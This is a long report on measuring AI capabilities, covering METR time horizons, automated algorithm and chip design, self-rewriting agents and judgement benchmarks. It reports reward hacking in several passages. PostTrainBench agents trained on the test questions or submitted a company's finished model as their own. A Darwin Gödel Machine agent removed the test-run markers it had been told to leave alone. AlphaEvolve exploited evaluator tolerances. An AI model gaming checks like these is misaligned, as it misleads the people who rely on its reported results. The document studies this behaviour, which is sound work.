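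No group of physicists took the same test, so the comparison relies on estimates of human performance by the people who set the problems. Astra does seem to have more breadth than any one physicist, since the researchers believed that no physicist had the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

Open problems in mathematics allow a comparison with a much stronger group: all the mathematicians who have tried and failed to solve them. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have solved several important ones, sometimes when prompted by people with no formal expertise in mathematics. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize and is about whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. Another, from percolation theory, concerns an endless grid of pipes, each open or blocked at random. An endless connected route becomes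 possible once the share of open pipes passes a certain threshold, and the conjecture is that no such route exists exactly at the threshold.

Proofs suit machines well because they are hard to find but easy to check. A program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so readers don't have to trust the system that found it. Machines can find some counterexamples by searching through enough cases, but no such search could prove the percolation result, which covers grids in every dimension from two upwards.

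A list of successes doesn't show how often the agents failed, and people posed the problems. Even so, it is hard to think of a stricter test of Littman's claim, because mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades and had strong reasons to solve them first.

### How METR measures time horizons

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a score near 100% doesn't show what a machine could do on a harder test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check.

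METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours.) Next, an AI agent makes six separate attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results, where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, and *α* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the data:

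ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. For an imaginary agent with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the same agent's horizon falls to about 26 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

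The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. When METR later enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they were weaker at tasks that require judgement.

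### Criticism of the time horizon

Some of the main criticisms concern the human times. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complained that METR had recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and had times from only about three successful attempts per task. METR also paid testers by the hour, so slow work earned them more, though this problem may be small because they also received bonuses for finishing quickly. In the enlarged collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

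If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how far this holds by including the uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, whereas Witkin's worry about slow testers implies that they are too long. ErnestScribbler could not tell from the data whether METR's stronger testers had done the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

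Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve. They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth, but warned that the curve might have another flat or steep stretch for longer tasks. Forecasts are even less certain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit the data equally well, but their predictions differ greatly.

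The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued that succeeding half the time is a low bar and shows little about reliability. For many jobs he is clearly right, since a firm would not keep a bookkeeper who got half the invoices wrong. A 50% success rate is more useful when a program can check the results, because the firm can run the agent several times and keep an answer that passes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but METR (2026) conceded that these are not fully independent of the 50% ones, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers.

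The trend is therefore better established than any particular number of hours. A firm can reasonably expect agents to manage much longer checkable software tasks soon, but it can't assume that the 27-hour figure will apply to its own work.

### Rebuilding existing programs

Writing long tasks with automatic scores is expensive, and timing people on them is even more expensive. Epoch AI and METR built the benchmark *MirrorCode* (2026) from existing software. An agent must recreate a program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original. It succeeds if its version gives the same outputs as the original on a set of tests. The original is an almost ideal specification because it gives the right output for any input the agent tries.

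Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The researchers guessed that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, and even two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the same model's 50% time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. One success cannot establish a 50% horizon, but it suggests that a model can handle much longer tasks when it can check every detail as it goes.

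No engineer did the task for comparison. Gotree's source code is public, so the model may have seen it in training. Rebuilding a program is also easier than creating one. Gotree's developers had already decided which commands biologists would need and what each should do, and those decisions can take up much of a software project.

### How scoring limits the choice of tasks

Test designers leave out tasks that they cannot score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that this biases AI benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. METR accepts much of this criticism. Its tasks come with all the necessary information, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or an outside contractor, not by somebody who knows the project. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than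 when a program scores it.

METR's first time-horizon study rated tasks for "messiness", which included features such as unclear feedback and surroundings that change while the agent works. Witkin pointed out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence of what agents can do now, but it does show that scores on tidy tasks can overstate a machine's abilities.

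The need for checkable answers affected which fields of physics the test covered. Chandra and colleagues found that hard calculations with definite answers arise naturally in quantum field theory but not in some other fields. They also pointed out that physicists reach such calculations only late in their work, after choosing a theory, a question worth asking and a way to make it precise. If calculations take up a fifth of a physicist's time, a machine could get a perfect score without being tested on the other four-fifths of the work.

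Training on scores can also teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task well. Mowshowitz described GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what its users wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he reported that most feedback from other users was also negative. METR's staff look for the same behaviour in their own tests by checking suspicious runs by hand, and METR has removed or rewritten tasks that agents could pass without doing the intended work.

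### Scored tasks on which people still lead

Counterexamples to Littman's claim are now hard to find among tasks done entirely on a computer. One of the better candidates is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes through 82 improvements. METR estimated, partly from interviews with two leading contributors, that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

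METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that the agents produced more improvement than people for the same money only when the budget was below a certain level, which ranged from $0 for the worst model to $3,300 for the best.

Humans led this contest on cost, but that lead may already be gone. The human figure is very uncertain, and both companies have since released much stronger models. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

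Human leads probably last longer in physical work, although machines are far ahead at some physical tasks. In 2025 a machine built by students at Purdue University solved a Rubik's cube in 0.103 seconds, while the fastest people need about three. But the students designed it for one object in a fixed position, and housework is much less uniform. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household tasks, each with exact success conditions that a program could check. The winning team scored about 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. People had already completed the tasks by steering the same simulated robot, and the organisers gave the teams 10,000 recordings of these demonstrations to learn from.

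A simulated kitchen has a definite goal and resets at once, so neither an unclear goal nor a lack of practice runs explains such a low score. A household task can take several minutes of continuous movement, and a robot that drops a plate early may be unable to finish. If almost every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce. Training in a real kitchen is harder still, because somebody has to put everything back and replace any broken plates after each attempt. The result dates from December 2025, so robots may have closed some of the gap since.

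## Experiments in which machines design algorithms, chips and other AI systems

Nearly every experiment in automated design uses the same loop. A machine proposes a design, an evaluator scores it, and the machine proposes changes to the best designs so far, until the money runs out or the scores stop improving. Ashby described this kind of selection in 1956, and Levin search is a version that tries every possible program. Recent systems differ from both mainly in making much better guesses about what to try next.

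Suppose the delivery firm wants a better route-planning program. An engineer writes a simple planner, marks the lines the machine may change, and writes an evaluator that runs each new planner on 1,000 old lists of addresses and adds up the lengths of the routes. The machine can then work alone for days. But the engineer has already decided which planners the machine may consider (the search space) and what makes one planner better than another (the score). The engineer therefore deserves some of the credit for any excellent planner the machine finds, though how much differs greatly between experiments.

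### Early searches for neural networks

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google applied the loop to neural networks in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Engineers normally choose a network's architecture, meaning the number and kind of its layers and the connections between them. For a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, Zoph and Le allowed 64 settings for each layer and let each layer connect to any earlier one. Fifteen layers give 64^15, or about 10^27, combinations before counting the connections. A second network proposed architectures. Zoph and Le briefly trained each proposed network, scored it on photographs not used in training, and used the score as the second network's reward.

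The search tried 12,800 architectures on 800 graphics processors. Zoph, Le and colleagues later reported that it took 28 days, which would be about 61 years on a single processor. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, compared with 3.74% for the closest human design, DenseNet. A newer version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46%, so the search used a great deal of computation to roughly match human designers.

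In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the search method contributes. They picked architectures at random from the options available to DARTS, a leading search method, and likewise let candidates share trained parts to save time. On the same photographs, random search had an average error of 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS. It did slightly better than DARTS on a test of predicting English text. Random search did this well because whoever chose the options had already made good networks easy to find. It is a useful check on any automated design system, because the gap between the two results is roughly what the system's search method added.

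AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Le described in 2020, removed most of the helpful options. It searched among programs built from about 65 basic mathematical operations, starting with empty ones. It copied a program, changed the copy at random, and kept it if it did better at telling two kinds of object apart in small images. Running on thousands of processor cores, it reinvented a simple neural network and the standard way of training one, then added refinements such as noise in the inputs. The best program was right 84.1% of the time, against 82.2% for a simple network that people had designed, though much better human designs existed. With so few restrictions on the search, good programs were also rare, as few as one in 10^12 on some easy problems.

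### Google's chip placement system

A computer chip contains large blocks of memory and millions of much smaller components, which engineers must arrange so that the wires are short and not too crowded. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to place the large blocks one at a time. Conventional software then placed the small components. Measuring a finished chip's speed and power use takes hours, so the researchers scored layouts using quick estimates of wire length, congestion and density. They reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts at least as good as those by Google's AI chip engineers, who could spend months on one.

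Critics thought the comparisons were too easy. Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, had praised the paper in *Nature* when it appeared. In 2023 he, Chung-Kuan Cheng and colleagues reconstructed the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested the method on public designs. Commercial software usually beat it, and so did simulated annealing, an old technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The researchers also found that a better substitute score often did not mean a better chip.

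In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that Cheng and Kahng's team had not first trained the network on earlier chips, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too soon, and had tested it on outdated kinds of chip. The critics pointed out that Google had reported comparable results on one design without training on earlier chips, in the notes on its public code. *Nature* investigated the original paper and left it in place with an addendum.

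By 2024 Google had used the system in three generations of its AI chips. For the newest, Google reported that the system's layouts had wires 6.2% shorter on average than its engineers' layouts. Google is unlikely to keep using layouts that make its chips worse, so the system is probably competitive with those engineers. Whether it beats the best conventional software is much less clear, because Google's chip designs are private and outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

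### Faster ways to multiply matrices

Comparisons are easier in matrix multiplication, where anyone can count the steps. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 grids using eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that using Strassen's method twice, on smaller and smaller blocks, multiplies two 4 × 4 grids with 49 multiplications. The textbook method needs 64.

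In 2022, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind turned the search for such methods into a one-player game. For 4 × 4 grids, the board is a 16 × 16 × 16 block of numbers. Each move subtracts a pattern that stands for one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros are left. Every finished game gives a correct method, so the score is the number of moves. DeepMind's program AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, played 1,600 games at a time on Google's AI chips for about a week. It found a 47-move method that works only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a different computer search to shorten AlphaTensor's method for 5 × 5 grids in that arithmetic from 96 multiplications to 95.

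AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers, and therefore for all ordinary numbers too. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator, "typically provided by the user", scores the results. Because the language model was trained on a great deal of code, it tends to suggest changes that make sense, whereas nearly all of AutoML-Zero's random changes were useless.

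The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for multiplication methods by adjusting numbers a little at a time. AlphaEvolve rewrote this program instead of working on the methods directly, and the score depended on how few multiplications the program's methods needed. AlphaEvolve therefore improved a program that itself designs algorithms, though only for this one problem.

Saving one multiplication out of 49 compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. For grids with 4,096 rows, six rounds need 48^6 multiplications instead of 49^6, or about 12% fewer. In 1970, Abraham Waksman published a method that needs only 46 multiplications, but its saving doesn't compound because it relies on *a* × *b* equalling *b* × *a*, which is true of numbers but not of blocks. A few weeks after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic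 found a 48-multiplication method that avoids complex numbers.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's most valuable result may be a short formula for assigning jobs to computers. A computer that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processor is idle, so poor assignments waste equipment. Google's researchers supplied a simulator that replayed past workloads and scored each formula by how much equipment it wasted this way. According to Novikov and colleagues, the best formula beat the engineers' own rule and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. By the time they published, Google had used it for more than a year.

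AlphaEvolve also made an operation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Gemini models generate AlphaEvolve's proposals, so an AI system improved the process that makes its successors, but a 1% saving is far from Good's intelligence explosion.

Google did not publish the cost of these searches. Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. The method doesn't seem to depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, and reports that models with downloadable weights gave good results for the money.

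People still have to set up each problem. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for instance, the effort to speed up calculations on encrypted data begins with a programmer supplying instructions, starting code and an evaluator. This setup can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Often they worked out what they wanted only by looking at unwanted results.

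### A learning rule that a machine discovered

A reinforcement learning rule determines how a program changes its behaviour after receiving a reward. Researchers have spent decades inventing better rules. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh, Greg Farquhar, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a machine invent one.

In one experiment, researchers trained a population of game-playing programs. Each program chose moves and also produced extra predictions, most of which had no assigned meaning. A separate network, the learning rule, took a stretch of play as input and set targets for the moves and predictions, and the program shifted its outputs towards those targets. An outer training process then adjusted the rule so that programs trained with it would earn more points in the games. In effect, this process also determined what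 the programs learned to predict.

The researchers discovered one rule on 57 Atari video games, using 1,024 processor cores for 64 hours. Programs using it scored almost 14 times as well as human reference players, averaged over the middle half of the results. The rule outperformed every published rule that people had designed, including DeepMind's own MuZero. It also outperformed the published human-made rules on 16 other games that were not used to discover it, where a rule adapted only to the quirks of the Atari games would probably have done badly. But people designed the network that contained the rule and the training process around it, and every game had a reliable score.

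### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system begins with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. In each round, the system picks an earlier agent from an archive, and that agent examines some of its failures and edits its own program, but not the language model. The system then gives the new agent a coding test and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

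The system picks agents at random, in proportion to a weight that depends on *s*, the share of test problems an agent solves, and *c*, the number of working agents already made from it:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *c*)

An agent that solves half the problems has a weight of 0.5 at first and 0.1 once it has four offspring. One that solves 20% and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05. The system therefore favours good agents but sometimes returns to poor ones, in case their descendants do better. Zhang and colleagues, who cited Stanley and Lehman as an influence, found that progress was slower without the archive.

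After 80 rounds, the best agent could fix 50% of the real software faults in one test, up from 20% at the start and close to the result of the best open-source agent that people had built. On a second test, with several programming languages, its score rose from 14% to 31%, higher than that of Aider, a popular agent. A run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The changes were sensible but familiar to engineers, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and picking the best. Stronger language models have since scored well above 50% on the first test without any self-rewriting.

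The system's designers fixed how it maintained the archive and picked the next agent, so it could not change either. Later systems relaxed this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can modify their own procedure for making modifications, and reports gains across several kinds of task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its descendants' results rather than its own. This measure, which the machine's designers still chose, is a better guide to long-term improvement because a mediocre agent may be good at producing excellent ones.

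### Agents that train other models

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model, but other agents now train models. A newly built language model, or base model, can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Companies turn it into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can do this training. The agent receives a small base model, one target test and ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor. It must find, collect and clean all the training data itself (*RSI-Master*, 2026). According to *AutoTrainess* (2026), the benchmark has seven target tests and four base models, and each test's weight in the overall score depends on how much the companies' own post-training had raised scores on that test.

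In the original study, from March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the companies had released. By November, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was much closer on at least one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these scores:

| Target test | Agent's versions (%) | Company's version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
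| Calling software functions | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| School arithmetic | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Medical questions | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Short Python programs | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The base model had a weighted average of 4.5%, so the agent achieved about 79% of the company's improvement. The comparison is unfair to both sides, because the agent had far less time and computing power than Alibaba's engineers, but they had to make one model that was good at everything. The agent could train a separate version for each test, which probably explains how it won at calling functions.

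The agent was furthest behind on writing, which another AI model judges. This fits Wei's rule that AI learns best where results are easy to verify. But the medical answers also need a judge, and the agent nearly matched the company on those, so the pattern is not strong. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap may already be smaller.

Some agents in the March study cheated by training on the questions in the target test, or by downloading the company's finished model and submitting it as their own work. Both tricks raise the score without the skill that the researchers wanted to measure. The researchers had to add a check for cheating, in effect a second part of the specification, which they had not needed for honest engineers.

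### Algorithms from 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science, several of which are new algorithms. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a single model produced most of them from one prompt each, which told it to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The solutions did not come from a loop that tested thousands of programs. For an algorithm, success meant a proof that it works and takes no more than a certain number of steps. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that each solution took about three hours of computing on average and that about 4,000 problems were attempted, so the model solved roughly one in eleven. OpenAI has not said which problems it failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026).

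One of the algorithms computes the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. OpenAI's takes about *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999. The difference is less than one part in a billion on any signal that a computer could store, and Aaronson did not expect anyone to use the new algorithm soon. It mattered because nobody had beaten *n* log *n* before. In November OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that, in a standard mathematical model of such calculations, the fastest possible method takes about *n* √(log *n*) steps. For a million measurements, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so this method could be usefully faster if its overheads turn out to be small.

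Another algorithm multiplies whole numbers. The method taught in schools takes about *n*^2 steps for numbers of *n* digits. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced this to *n* log *n*, which most specialists believed was the best possible. OpenAI's algorithm takes very slightly fewer steps. Mowshowitz thought this was probably the most shocking result of the release, although it has no practical use yet.

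OpenAI also improved matrix multiplication for very large grids. Repeating AlphaEvolve's method takes about *n*^2.79 multiplications for grids with *n* rows, and the best theoretical method before October took about *n*^2.37. OpenAI reduced the exponent to 2.25. Mowshowitz knew of no case where the new method was faster in practice. In November OpenAI published a paper arguing that no method can have a lower exponent. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a computer has checked the proof only for methods that never divide. Kasanmascheff also reports a conflicting claim, by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, that the best possible exponent is 2. These exponents ignore constant factors, as Hutter's theorem did, so they are exact scores for theoretical purposes but a poor guide to a firm's electricity costs.

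Models from both leading American companies have also helped overturn theorists' assumptions about how fast some problems can be solved. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, with a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, found a faster way to tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious method takes about *n*^2 steps, and theirs takes *n*^1.9992. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, but many theorists had assumed that no such saving was possible. Later in October, Aaronson reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the work for formulas like those that need a million-row table for 20 variables must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm's work grows a little more slowly, but still too fast for machines or people to solve the hardest large cases.

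The last example is the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found a method that takes a constant number of steps for each possible cable, multiplied by a factor that never goes above four on any map that could exist. An earlier method avoided this factor but relied on random choices. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) avoided both the factor and the random choices in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credited all the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

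In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that uses brute force to find the best possible procedure for tiny maps and then applies it to pieces of a large one. They proved that no method based on comparing costs could be faster, apart from a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast their algorithm was. The new method also works by comparing costs, and it takes a constant number of steps per cable, so their algorithm must too. The model therefore showed what speed is possible, but people already had a program that was just as good in theory.

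### Who wrote the score

People now define much less of the search space. Zoph and Le offered 64 settings for each layer. AlphaEvolve's users supply a starting program, which the language model can rewrite in almost any way. OpenAI's October prompts listed no options, so the search space was anything the model could write. However, the model had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, which helped it decide what to try. Li and Talwalkar's check, a comparison with random choice, would give the opposite result here from the one it gave for neural networks, because nobody would find these proofs by choosing text at random.

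People's role in setting the score has shrunk much less. They wrote the evaluators for AlphaEvolve, chose the games for the learning rule and selected the 4,000 problems. Writing an evaluator takes skill even in mathematics. Terence Tao, who helped test AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, reported that it tended to exploit weaknesses in the evaluator, such as a tolerance for small errors. The researchers then had to rewrite the evaluator and start again. Mowshowitz also observed that nobody had yet shown AI to be better than people at making conjectures, which is how mathematicians decide what is worth proving.

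Machines have written good intermediate scores. In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's performance moment by moment. GPT-4 revised each formula based on the training results. Robots trained with its formulas outperformed those trained with human experts' formulas on 83% of 29 tasks. DeepMind's learning rule did something similar when it selected what to predict. In both cases, people chose a fixed measure of success, such as distance run or points won, and that measure determined which intermediate scores were good.

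Results are less encouraging when an agent can alter the final measure. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from pretending to have run tests. They scored each agent using special markers in its records that showed whether a test had really been run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. Judged on whether agents still pretended, it did worse than the original.

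A few systems choose their own next goals. In OMNI, a 2023 system, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune had a language model pick tasks that were both learnable and interesting for a simulated player. The player learned more than when it practised random tasks. But the researchers had mixed a few tasks they considered worthwhile with many dull or hopeless ones, and they judged the model's choices by how well the player did at the worthwhile ones. The experiment is evidence that a model can predict human interests, at least in an easy case. A harder test would let a system write the scoring rule for a new problem, such as what counts as a better delivery service, and then show the resulting designs to people who did not know whether a person or a machine had written the rule.

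## Experiments on tasks with no complete score

METR ran a similar test in 2026. In one judgement task from Kinniment and colleagues' November study, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff rated the designs. No program could have rated them, because a good evaluation has to measure something researchers care about, separate strong models from weak ones and be hard to cheat on, and researchers can disagree about which of these matters most.

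Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true, because a design could just meet a standard for competent work and still not be worth running. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) similarly interprets them as promising work that METR could not use. On that reading, the models improved a good deal in a year but did not yet save METR's researchers any effort.

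In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably the task that METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5, with a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. A test of this kind scores a model against the raters' opinions, so a model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Such a test can show that a model is worse than people, but it would be a poor way to find out that a model is better.

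METR had only a few judgement tasks, so it's hard to estimate how fast models are improving at them. The change in a year is encouraging for anyone who expects machines to acquire judgement, but two or three ratings are too few to calculate doubling times like those METR gives for checkable tasks.

### Research work at Epoch AI

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more.

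A model can average 82% and never pass, and this is common in professional work. A report with sound data, clear charts and the wrong main conclusion might earn most of the marks and still be unpublishable. Employers care about how long a person needs to find and fix the error. The outcome also depends on whom the models are compared with. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on a task that involved analysing a data centre.

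In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last failing may be the most serious for automation, because an agent that can't tell its draft is worse has no reason to keep revising it. On a checkable task, the agent could learn from the test results that its draft was worse.

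Epoch is one research group, so its standard must partly reflect how its staff like to work. A human newcomer would usually get months of feedback to learn those preferences. The study is therefore good evidence that these models could not replace Epoch's staff in November 2026, but weaker evidence about what they could do after a similar period of feedback.

### Freelance projects and office documents

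The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers left out projects that required talking to the client or waiting to see results, such as improving a website's search ranking.

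An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Manus, the best agent in the original study, reached 2.5%, or six projects. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a month later, reached 3.75%. Many of the failures had little to do with taste, such as damaged files, missing parts of the job, or a house that changed shape from one drawing to the next.

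For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks, such as writing a legal brief, a care plan or a sales forecast, took a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and said which they preferred. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

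OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor test with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on this test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gain is hard to interpret without the score, and outsiders can't run the test.

The scores on the two benchmarks differ so much partly because the work is different. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models produce easily, while many freelance projects need video, sound or three-dimensional models. The freelance scores also come from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. But neither benchmark has an automatic check that captures quality, so the lack of one can't explain the gap between 83% and 4%. Machines can do well on tasks that require judgement if the brief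 is good and the materials are ones they can handle.

GPT-5 did worse on some GDPval tasks when Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote them to less than half their original length, leaving out context that a coworker might already know. Even the full tasks omit much of what makes jobs difficult. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its software tests and real work. Among other differences, the tests involve no other agents, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes are seldom punished. GDPval shares most of these features. A model that wins 83% of its comparisons has shown that it can write a sales forecast when asked, but GDPval doesn't measure whether it would notice that a firm needed one.

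### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a direct comparison between an automatic score and an expert's opinion, because the same code can receive both. METR made this comparison in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), using real tasks from its trial of how AI tools affected experienced programmers, which its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) also describes. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR checked the results against tests written by the projects' maintainers.

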